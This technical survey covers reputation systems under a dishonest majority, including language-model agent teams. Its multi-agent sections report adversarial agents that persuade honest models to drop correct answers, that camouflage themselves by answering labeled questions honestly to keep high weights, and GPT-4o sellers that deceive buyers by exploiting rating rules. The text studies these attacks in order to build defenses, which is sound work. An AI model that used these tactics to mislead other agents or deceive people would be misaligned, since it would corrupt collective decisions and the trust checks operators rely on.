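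The two averages can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, but the closer they are, the more observations an agent needs. If each average differs from 1/2 by c, the probability of misjudging a neighbor after n observations is at most exp(−2nc²). To get this below 1%, an agent needs about 920 observations if the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, but only 22 if they are 0.83 and 0.17.

Lies that an agent accepts early can permanently shift the final number. Yemini and colleagues therefore have agents observe one another before they start averaging, which reduces the possible shift exponentially. In simulations with averages of 0.55 and 0.45, 15 honest agents faced up to 30 malicious ones that coordinated their attacks. When agents waited 150 rounds, the error was negligible in every case. The classical result would have allowed at most two malicious agents in this network.

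Some decisions can't wait for repeated observations. Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, studied a center that receives one yes-or-no report and one trust value from each robot. They tested two methods:

- The two-stage method uses the trust values to decide which robots to believe, then combines only those robots' reports. It needs an upper limit on the share of malicious robots.
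- The joint method estimates at the same time which robots are malicious, how often they report falsely, and what the right answer is. It doesn't need that limit but takes more computation.

In a hardware test, 11 robots drove around a model road network and reported on traffic during a Sybil attack. Senders were classified correctly from their radio signals about 83% of the time. Against a malicious majority, the center got 30.5% of decisions wrong with the two-stage method and 29.0% with the joint method. These error rates are too high for most purposes, but a larger team could do better.

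The required quality of the signal follows from a simple count. If the center believes honest robots with probability P and malicious ones with probability Q, it believes more honest robots than malicious ones on average as long as

share of malicious robots < P / (P + Q)

This is another form of the condition for trust values in the section on the evaluator's own experience. Cavorsi and colleagues' printed formula has P twice in the denominator, but their derivation leads to this version. The measured values were P = 0.835 and Q = 0.169, which put the limit at 83% malicious robots. Above the limit, the two-stage method ignores all reports and picks whichever answer was more likely beforehand.

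Below the limit, more witnesses help again, even if most of them lie. Suppose 70% of robots are malicious and always lie, honest robots never make mistakes, and the center follows the majority of the robots it believes, flipping a coin to break ties. With these signals, it decides correctly about 85% of the time with 10 robots and more than 99.9% with 100, assuming the signal errors are independent. Cavorsi and colleagues also assume that malicious robots don't coordinate their reports and that the center knows how accurate the signal is.

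A radio signal can show that two messages have different senders, but not that either sender is honest, so seven dishonest robots, each with its own transmitter, would pass this test.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Cost | Privacy | Delay | Whom the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | About 2 cents for a false report on one's own service, or the full price for a rival | Links a purchase to an opinion | None after the purchase | The payment ledger |
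| Fee or deposit | Has to grow with the gain from lying | Leaves a payment trail | A deposit stays locked until any audit ends | Whoever decides that a report is false |
| Limit per owner | One identity check per witness | The issuer learns who the witness is | The check comes before the first report | The issuer |
| Audit | The price of checking the work | The auditor may see confidential work | As long as the outcome takes to appear | The auditor |
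| Radio signal | Suitable receivers | Reveals the sender's direction | From one message to several hundred | The receiver and its calibration |

ERC-8004 is designed to use ordinary feedback for small purchases and stronger checks for large ones. Under the standard, an independent validator could put up a stake and rerun a task, supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or rely on a secure chip to certify it.

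These options trade computation against delay. Larin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which a cryptographic proof for a single run of ResNet-50, an image classifier, took more than 24 hours. They also describe an approach that needs less computation because it releases the result at once and requires a proof only if someone disputes it. Both sides of a dispute risk a deposit, and the result isn't final until the time for disputes has passed. These methods can show that a program ran as promised, but if the freight service used outdated data, its prices would be wrong even with valid proofs.

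The right requirement depends on who is lying. If one owner controls most of the false accounts, a limit per owner may restore an honest majority at a modest price. But if seven real competitors each buy one query, they can show valid receipts, pass an identity check and put down deposits, so only an audit will expose them. An operator that can afford a dozen audits should therefore save them for disputed providers and be more likely to select those with the largest orders.

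## Teams of language-model agents with a dishonest majority

Developers often have several language models answer the same question, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. The agents may vote, or they may debate by reading one another's answers and revising their own. Some teams use a coordinator, usually another language model, which reads all the answers and writes the final one. In each case, whoever combines the answers is the evaluator, the other agents are the witnesses, and their answers are the testimony. The evaluator has to estimate the correct answer instead of a provider's quality.

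Simple votes and beta scores just count a false report, but in a team that uses debate or a coordinator, a language model also reads the argument that comes with the report and may be persuaded. A team that starts with an honest majority can therefore end up with most of its agents backing a lie.

### How often models give in to a wrong majority

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open-weight models (models anyone can download) of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated agents and answered again. When three of the six were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9%. Six correct agents had a much smaller effect, raising the share of mistakes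 the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The simulated agents gave no reasons, so these changes were due only to how many agents gave each answer.

When six other agents gave wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B 79.6%, Mistral-7B 61.3% and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. But Gemma rarely changed its answers at all, correcting just 5% of its mistakes when all six agents were right.

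Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much lower rates. They showed 12 open-weight models a question together with seven identical wrong answers, and the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. Part of the gap may come from asking a model to answer twice, since models in Qu and colleagues' experiment changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six agents only said they were unsure. Neither study included the strongest current models, which may resist wrong answers better.

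One honest dissenter doesn't reliably help a model resist a wrong majority. In Asch's experiments with people, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues divided their agents into groups, for example by model family or by an arbitrary color. When a majority from the model's own group gave a wrong answer, the model adopted it 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct dissenter from that group made almost no difference, and adding one from the other group raised the rate to 21.4%. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these group effects.

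*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a betting market, using ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B and questions with two possible answers. Agents in the market bet on the answers and keep their winnings, so those that have been accurate can bet more on later questions. A single honest agent was right 70.2% of the time.

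| Honest agents | Malicious agents | Debate | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 67.3% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 8 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 44.0% | 59.6% |

Debate did better than the market while most agents were honest, but with only one honest agent in ten it did worse than a coin flip. The market did better once more than half the agents were dishonest, probably because each agent's winnings act like a weight learned from outcomes. Even so, an evaluator that knew which agent was honest would do better to ask only that agent.

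### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, designed a system for teams in which most agents may be malicious. It works as follows:

1. Every agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5.
2. The agents answer a question, exchange messages if the team's structure allows it, and revise their answers.
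3. A trusted coordinator model receives the answers together with the scores and writes the final answer. In teams without messages, a formula picks the answer closest in meaning to the score-weighted average.
4. A judge rates the final answer with a reward r between −1 and 1.
5. The system works out how much each agent contributed to the final answer.
6. It updates each score:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

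where η sets the speed of learning.

If agents exchange messages, the judge reads the log and gives each agent a share of the responsibility for the final answer, such as 0.4 or 0.2. A large share raises an agent's score if the answer was good and lowers it if the answer was bad. The agents never see the shares, which makes the shares harder to manipulate.

For teams whose agents don't exchange messages, an agent's contribution can be its Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's reward. This is the average change in the reward when the agent joins, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. The number of possible subteams doubles with each extra agent, so this method is practical only for small teams.

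The printed update formula changes scores in the wrong direction when it is used with Shapley values and the team's reward is negative. Suppose one honest agent and two liars vote, and the reward r is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a tie or an empty team. The liars win, so r is −1. The honest agent's Shapley value is 0.67 and each liar's is −0.83. Multiplying these values by r lowers the honest agent's score and raises the liars'. An implementation that uses Shapley values should leave out r, because those values already add up to the team's reward.

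The scores also take time to overcome a dishonest majority. The updates in Ebrahimi and colleagues' printed examples fit an η of about 0.1. Suppose three liars always vote together against two honest agents, and the judge blames the liars equally. Each wrong answer then multiplies a liar's score by 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.967. The honest agents win a weighted vote once their scores are more than 1.5 times the liars', and this takes 12 wrong answers. With four liars and one honest agent, it takes 55 wrong answers.

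### Results with three or four adversaries among five

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of two honest and three adversarial agents, all running the same small model. In one structure, the system drew six random links between agents for each question. In another, the agents formed a chain ordered by credibility and exchanged messages only with their neighbors. The table compares accuracy, in percent, when the coordinator didn't see the scores and when it did. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-MS has multiple-choice questions on mathematics and statistics, and the research questions are open-ended.

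| Model | Structure | GSM8K | MMLU-MS | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random links | 39.5 → 47.5 | 20.5 → 35.5 | 1 → 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chain | 23 → 43 | 28 → 44 | 64 → 84 |
| Mistral 7B | Random links | 6 → 12 | 12 → 21 | 72 → 86 |
| Mistral 7B | Chain | 2 → 13 | 26 → 32 | 84 → 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random links | 65 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 43 | 42 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chain | 50 → 60 | 42 → 52 | 85 → 90 |

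The scores helped in every case but one. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, they added between 5.5 and 15 points. But guessing would get 25% of the four-option MMLU-MS questions right, and Mistral with random links stayed below that even with the scores. The 1% for Llama on research questions is so far below the other results that something besides the adversaries may have contributed to it.

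The adversaries were also less consistent than a real coalition might be. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote beat credibility scoring even though three of the five agents were adversarial. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, either as a tactic or because honest agents persuaded them. On MMLU-MS, credibility scoring beat the vote. Its accuracy stayed near 31%, not far above guessing, whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%.

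Without any messages between agents, the Llama team got 57.6% of GSM8K problems right with the scores and 54.0% with equal weights. Both figures are higher than those for the teams that exchanged messages, but those teams also combined their answers differently, so messages may not explain the whole difference.

The independent evidence in this system comes from the judge, GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the agents. The judge can compare answers with reference solutions, but the research questions have no single correct answer. For those, the system depends on the judge's own assessment. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as the judge instead, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded faulty code despite having a reference solution and tests. The team solved 12% to 16% of these tasks, compared with 32% for a single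 agent before any communication.

Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might as well do the task itself. This objection is weaker if the system only needs to judge a small sample of questions.

### Labeled questions instead of a constant judge

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) describes a method that weights each agent in a team by its record on questions with known answers. The method records which answers each agent supports or rejects and ignores its arguments. An agent that is usually wrong can get a negative weight. The method needed only about 25 labeled questions for a team of Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. In the hardest test, two of the three agents argued for wrong answers.

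| Task | Majority vote | Weighted by record |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | 36.9% | 89.2% |
| Medical questions (yes, no or maybe) | 20.9% | 84.0% |
| General multiple-choice questions | 43.3% | 72.1% |

On the true-or-false claims, the weighted team scored 75.8% with no adversaries and higher with two, because an agent that consistently denies the truth reveals the correct answer. A standard method that estimates reliability without any labels scored only 17.8%, because it mistook the coalition for the honest agents. This is the mirror-image problem from crowdsourcing, and a few labels were enough to solve it.

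Discussion did more harm than good here too. The adversaries persuaded some honest agents, and a simpler version of the method improved from 74% to 93% when it used only answers given before the discussion. A team under threat should therefore record every agent's first answer before any agent reads the others'.

The 25 labels help only if agents behave the same way afterwards. An agent can camouflage itself by answering the labeled questions honestly, which gives it a good weight until the operator fits the weights again. If the adversarial role moves from one agent to another, past records can become useless. Negative weights are also risky against liars who know about them, for the reasons given in the section on correcting false reports.

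*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses camouflage by checking each new answer as well as the agent's history. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and a second program looks for suspicious behavior. On the MATH benchmark, the system averaged 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. But only three of its ten agents were malicious, and its quality score partly rewards agreement with other agents, so these results don't show that the system works when more than half the agents are malicious.

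The peer-ranking network of Larin and colleagues has the same weakness, although ranking raised its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 68.7% with a majority vote to 85.9%.

An agent's stated confidence can't replace labels, because a liar can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore has each agent rate its neighbors' messages itself. This removes the false confidence figures but makes the system depend more on each agent's ability to resist a persuasive message.

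### Are ten copies ten witnesses?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which breaks Condorcet's independence premise even if every copy is honest. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, N agents are worth roughly

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a ρ of 0.7 even a million copies are worth no more than 1.43 independent agents.

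Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and the team breaks ties at random. A simple model of copies with a ρ of 0.7 assumes that they all give the same answer on 70% of questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.76.

| | One agent | Ten independent agents | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
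| Effective number | 1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Majority is right | 70% | 90% | 76% |
| All agents are wrong | 30% | 0.0006% | 21% |

The last row matters most for an evaluator that treats unanimity as proof. Ten copies of the same agent would all be wrong on about one question in five, which would almost never happen with ten independent agents.

Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 between honest copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy. The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training step that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

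Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. They give a formula for the error rate of an infinitely large majority:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each agent's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to underlie the agents' votes. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.59. If each model were 70% accurate, a vote among an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for one model.

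In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that together they were worth 2.2 independent judges. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. Better weighting of their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved, even when it used the correct answers.

More capable models aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors overlapped so much that the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based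 Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and roles outperformed 16 identical ones.

Copies of one model can thus have the same effect as a dishonest majority, even when no agent lies. Suppose seven of ten agents run one model and always agree, while the other three run different models and err independently. The seven decide every vote, so the team is only as accurate as their shared model, which is right 70% of the time. If each model gets one vote, accuracy rises to 78%. *MiniRep* similarly caps the influence of agents that share a model, but it assumes the operator knows which model each agent runs.

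A cap based on the provider's name isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between models from the same provider (0.40). An operator should measure shared errors on labeled questions, and can use the same questions to estimate each agent's reliability.

Close agreement isn't evidence of collusion either. In Begin and colleagues' tests, errors had a correlation of 0.70 between honest copies and 0.34 between malicious ones. A filter that removed the agents with the most similar errors would have removed the honest ones.

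## Testing a reputation system against a dishonest majority

Most of the methods in the earlier sections did well in their designers' own tests, but several still fail when most witnesses lie. An operator who wants to use one should retest it under conditions that resemble their own market. The test can use a fully simulated market or add simulated lies to real ratings.

### A test procedure

1. Decide what the attackers know and how much they can spend.
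2. Vary the dishonest share of witnesses from 0 to 90% in steps of ten points, with extra runs at 45% and 55%.
3. Run each attack alone, then combine attacks, for example by letting a lying majority also change identities.
4. Let the attackers choose their strategy after they have seen the rule.
5. Run the same markets with an evaluator that ignores all witnesses and relies on its own purchases.
6. Repeat the runs often enough to see how much the results vary, using the same random seeds for every method.

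*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* adopts Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assumes that attackers know the system's rules. The attackers' budget should be set in money, because a limit on the number of accounts barely constrains them where accounts are cheap.

Increasing the share of dishonest witnesses in small steps can reveal weaknesses that appear below 50%. In the 2008 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Zhang and Cohen's personalized approach performed worse when 40% of buyers were dishonest, because it still gave some weight to majority opinion. Above 50% it used only the evaluator's own comparisons, so a test that jumped from 30% to 60% would have missed the problem.

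An attacker that adapts can do far more damage than one that always lies. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who files as many false reports as possible without ever falling below the system's reputation threshold. A witness with v true reports and f false ones has, in the basic version, a reputation of

(v + 2) / (v + f + 3)

and the threshold is 2/3. A new witness that lies at once drops to 2/4 and fails. But the reputation stays at 2/3 or more as long as v is at least 2f, so a patient attacker can lie in every third report forever.

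Where no such formula is available, the tester can search for a good attack by varying the share of false reports, the day of the first lie, the targets and the age of the accounts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), a study of the system that lets users of the social network X rate one another's fact-checking notes, suggests two more attacks to try. An attacker who knows the update rule could rate many notes honestly to gain influence, then use it on a few targets. A group could also shift the benchmark that the system uses to judge every rater. The tester should repeat the search after each change to the defense.

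An evaluator that ignores witnesses is a serious competitor. *Towards a Comprehensive Testbed to Evaluate the Robustness of Reputation Systems*, by Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang, discusses ART, an older test environment in which agents appraise paintings and can ask one another for opinions. The winning entry didn't use other agents' reputation reports.

### What each measure hides

| Measure | Calculation | What it hides |
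|---|---|---|
| Error in the score | Average distance between a provider's score and its true success rate | Whether the errors change which provider comes first |
| Honest providers wrongly rejected | Share of honest providers that score below the cutoff | How many dishonest providers pass |
| Utility lost | What the best provider would have earned the evaluator, minus what it did earn | Whether a few evaluators bear most of the loss |
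| Share of dealings captured by colluders | Colluding providers' share of honest evaluators' purchases | How large those purchases are |
| Money needed to reach a given rank | The least an attacker must spend to get its provider there | What the rank is worth to the attacker, and whether the ranking helps anyone |

Suppose two providers succeed 60% and 50% of the time. Scores of 0.54 and 0.55 are off by only 0.055 on average, but they rank the worse provider first. Scores of 0.40 and 0.30 are off by 0.20 but keep the right order, so they are more useful to an evaluator that only needs to pick the better provider.

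Measures of how well a filter detects liars can mislead too. If 80% of witnesses lie, a filter that rejects everyone is right about 80% of them and never lets a liar through. Zhang and colleagues' 2008 comparison therefore used Matthews' correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of liars rejected, TN honest witnesses kept, FP honest witnesses rejected, and FN liars kept. The result is 1 for perfect detection, 0 for chance and −1 if the filter misclassifies every witness. For the filter that rejects everyone, TN and FN are both 0, so the numerator is 0 and the filter gets no credit.

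Strict rules tend to hurt honest newcomers first. *ReputationChain* (2026), a reputation system for supply chains, measures the share of honest newcomers left below its trust threshold and, separately, the share of malicious agents with high trust. It also divides the attackers' average reputation by the honest agents' average, but this ratio can be well below 1 even if one attacker has the highest reputation.

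Tests of a reputation system need to measure its usefulness as well as the cost of an attack, because a score that never changes is impossible to manipulate but useless. Ramji and colleagues therefore tested Anduin on both.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) also reports attackers' return on investment in a simulation. Colluders earned a return of 335% when the network used no trust scores, but their return was negative under the proposed defense once verified evidence covered half of the cases. Attackers still lost about 79% of what they spent when either of two safeguards was switched off, so most of the protection came from a third, which penalizes attackers when verified evidence exposes them. Testers should switch off parts of a defense in this way, because otherwise an operator may keep parts that do nothing.

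### The 2012 marketplace test

The most useful early test of reputation systems against a lying majority was an undergraduate project by Lizi Zhang at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In March 2012, it compared four models under six attacks. Zhang and colleagues published the same results at a conference on trust management the same year.

The simulated market has 20 buyers, ten honest sellers and ten dishonest ones. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, receive half of all purchases. Each buyer makes one purchase a day for 100 days. When an honest buyer is due to buy from a large seller, it picks the one with the higher score, and afterwards it rates the purchase truthfully. Attackers praise dishonest sellers and criticize honest ones. There are six attackers in the minority attacks and 14 in the majority attacks. The measure is

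robustness = (honest large seller's sales − dishonest large seller's sales) / (honest buyers × days × 1/2)

R is 1 if honest buyers always choose the honest large seller, −1 if they always choose the dishonest one, and 0 if they choose at random. The dishonest seller's share of these purchases is (1 − R)/2. The table shows averages over 50 runs. R can be slightly above 1 or below −1 because the large sellers don't get exactly half of the purchases in every run.

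| Attack | Attackers among 20 buyers | Whitby filter | iCLUB | TRAVOS | Personalized approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lying | 6 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Camouflage | 6 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Changing identities | 6 | −0.48 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Constant lying | 14 | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Camouflage | 14 | −0.63 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| Changing identities | 14 | −0.60 | −0.16 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

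The Whitby filter follows the majority, so when 14 attackers lied constantly, it sent honest buyers to the dishonest seller 99% of the time. Its score under camouflage is less extreme only because the average includes the early days, when the attackers told the truth.

TRAVOS and the personalized approach performed fairly well against constant lying. Most of their mistakes came early, when buyers had too little shared experience to discount the liars heavily. Camouflage hurt TRAVOS more because the attackers' initial truthful period raised most of their trust scores slightly above 0.5, and 14 such attackers outweighed the honest witnesses.

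Both models failed when the attackers also changed identities. Each attacker used a new account every day, so no account built up a record that a buyer could check. TRAVOS had almost no basis for discounting their testimony. The personalized approach fell back on public trust, which measures agreement with the majority.

Attackers who open a new account every day also make the term "dishonest share" ambiguous. Fourteen of them use 1,400 accounts in 100 days. Even when attackers are the minority, six of them have used 18 accounts by the third day, more than the 14 honest buyers have. A tester should say whether the share counts owners, accounts or reports.

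iCLUB's results varied much more between runs. Its standard deviations under constant lying and changing identities by a majority were 0.33 and 0.26, while no other result in the table has one above 0.12. A buyer that often deals with one large seller can judge it by its own purchases, but it judges the other seller with iCLUB's global part, which a lying majority can mislead. Lizi Zhang explains that the buyer may settle on either seller, as long as that seller keeps the higher score.

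If each of the six honest buyers picked one seller at random and stayed with it for the whole run, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 1/√6, or about 0.41, which is close to the result for constant lying. An average near 0 could therefore mean that some buyers do very well while others lose almost every time. Under camouflage, iCLUB did well because, by the time the lying began, honest buyers already knew the honest large seller from their own purchases.

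The test has no evaluator that ignores witnesses, but its score is easy to work out. The honest sellers always deliver and the dishonest ones never do, so one purchase from either large seller is enough to tell them apart. A buyer that picks its first large seller at random makes half a bad purchase on average, out of about 50. Its robustness is

1 − 2 × 0.5/50 = 0.98

None of the four models reached this score in any majority attack. As printed, the formula for a seller's score adds up only other buyers' ratings, so a buyer using a model that scored −1.00 kept returning to a seller that had cheated it about 50 times. The table therefore compares how well the models screen testimony, but it doesn't show that testimony was useful in this market. A harder market, in which good sellers sometimes fail and buyers rarely use the same seller twice, would be a fairer test of testimony's value.

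### Discounting first and filtering second

Lizi Zhang then combined the models in pairs. In one order, TRAVOS or the personalized approach first gives each witness a trust value, the system drops all witnesses below 0.5, and the Whitby filter or iCLUB screens the rest. In the reverse order, the filter goes first and the other model discounts the remaining ratings. These are the results with 14 attackers:

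| Models | Order | Constant lying | Camouflage | Changing identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVOS and Whitby filter | Discount first | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
| TRAVOS and Whitby filter | Filter first | −1.01 | −0.55 | −0.59 |
| TRAVOS and iCLUB | Discount first | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| TRAVOS and iCLUB | Filter first | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Personalized and Whitby filter | Discount first | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
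| Personalized and Whitby filter | Filter first | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| Personalized and iCLUB | Discount first | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Personalized and iCLUB | Filter first | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

With six attackers, all the pairs that discount first scored between 0.86 and 1.01.

The order of discounting and filtering matters because the Whitby filter removes honest witnesses when they are the minority, and discounting afterward cannot restore them. According to Lizi Zhang, discounting first works because it usually puts attackers' trust slightly below the 0.5 cutoff, which removes them completely, so the filter receives mostly honest ratings. TRAVOS combined with the Whitby filter failed under camouflage because the attackers' trust was slightly above the cutoff.

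The combination looks promising, but the test didn't include the cutoff without the second filter, so the cutoff alone may explain most of the improvement. The test also had no honest newcomers, so it can't show how many of them a cutoff of 0.5 would exclude.

The third doubt is about the explanation. A new account whose only rating agrees with a lying majority has a public trust of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 0.67. If the personalized approach relies mainly on public trust for such accounts, they should pass the cutoff, yet the approach scored 1.00 when combined with the Whitby filter. Anyone who copies the design should check what trust values new accounts actually get.

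### Later tests

Irissappane and colleagues soon repeated the test of single models in a larger market with 40 buyers, 28 of them dishonest in the majority attacks, and 200 sellers. They added Yu and Singh's version of weighted majority. These are the results for the majority attacks:

| Model | Constant lying | Camouflage | Changing identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitby filter | −0.99 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
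| iCLUB | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| TRAVOS | 0.16 | −0.57 | −0.98 |
| Yu and Singh | 0.82 | 0.63 | −0.98 |
| Personalized approach | 0.74 | 0.94 | −1.00 |

TRAVOS fell from 0.66 to 0.16 under constant lying, probably because buyers had fewer sellers in common. If buyers spread their purchases from the ordinary sellers at random, two buyers share about 3.4 of those sellers after 20 days in the first market but only 0.5 in the larger one. TRAVOS needed about 80 days to become effective, while the personalized approach needed about 15.

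The personalized approach's score of 0.74 has a standard deviation of 0.45. Since scores can hardly exceed 1, the approach must have scored about 0 or lower in some runs. Yu and Singh's method did best against constant lying, but it scored −0.95 when only 12 of the 40 buyers changed identities, because it gives every new account full weight.

Jiang, Zhang and Ong (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model for Constructing Robust Trust Networks*, tested MET in the larger market. With MET, a buyer repeatedly changes which witnesses it trusts and how much weight each gets, and keeps the version that best matches its own experience. They found MET more robust than five earlier models, but selective liars later defeated it in tests by Parhizkar and colleagues.

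Reputation systems can also be tested on attacks by real people. In *A Fuzzy Logic Based Reputation Model Against Unfair Ratings*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2013) used ratings from a cyber competition, a significant share of which came from colluding attackers. They reported that their model, which weighs ratings by age, similarity and the witness's experience, resisted these attacks better than existing models. Using recorded attacks avoids the bias that can arise when the same person designs both the attacks and the defense, but it can't show how attackers would adapt to a new defense.

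Language models can supply attackers that do respond. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers. Sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. The sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system on their own. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if a buyer successfully challenged the claim.

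This setup tests dishonest sellers, so testing dishonest witnesses would also require giving buyers a reason to lie. GPT-4o is far behind current models, which may find exploits it missed.

### Common faults in published tests

Designers often write the attacks used to test their own models. They may overlook an attack for the same reason they failed to defend against it, and they can tune their model to the attacks they chose. In the 2008 comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested the personalized approach, which two of them had designed, and picked the weight on private trust that gave it the best results. They also tuned one of TRAVOS's settings, so the comparison wasn't one-sided. But an operator who doesn't know how many witnesses lie can't choose the best weight in advance. In a fairer test, the designers would fix all settings first, and someone else would design the attacks.

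Testing against fixed attack strategies makes a defense look stronger than it is. In Lizi Zhang's test, the attackers followed a script and didn't know about the cutoff at 0.5. An attacker who did know would tell the truth just often enough to keep its accounts above the cutoff. TRAVOS with the Whitby filter failed under camouflage, scoring −0.57, which suggests that this strategy could succeed, although the camouflage attackers crossed the cutoff without trying to.

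Averages across mild and severe attacks are misleading because attackers choose which attack to use. The personalized approach averages 0.58 over the six attacks in the 2012 test, but an attacker would pick the one against which it scores −1.00. Parhizkar and colleagues concluded that ITEA competes with MET and TRAVOS on average. With 90% dishonest witnesses, ITEA's failure rate averaged 0.27 over five kinds of lying but was 0.62 for the worst.

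In *MiniRep*, Zhang and colleagues tested teams of language models under 112 combinations of team, attack and choice of corrupted agents, and reported more than the average result. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, their method beat all seven alternatives in 84 of the 112 combinations. At least one alternative did as well or better in the other 28, so an operator should check the results for the combinations closest to its own system.
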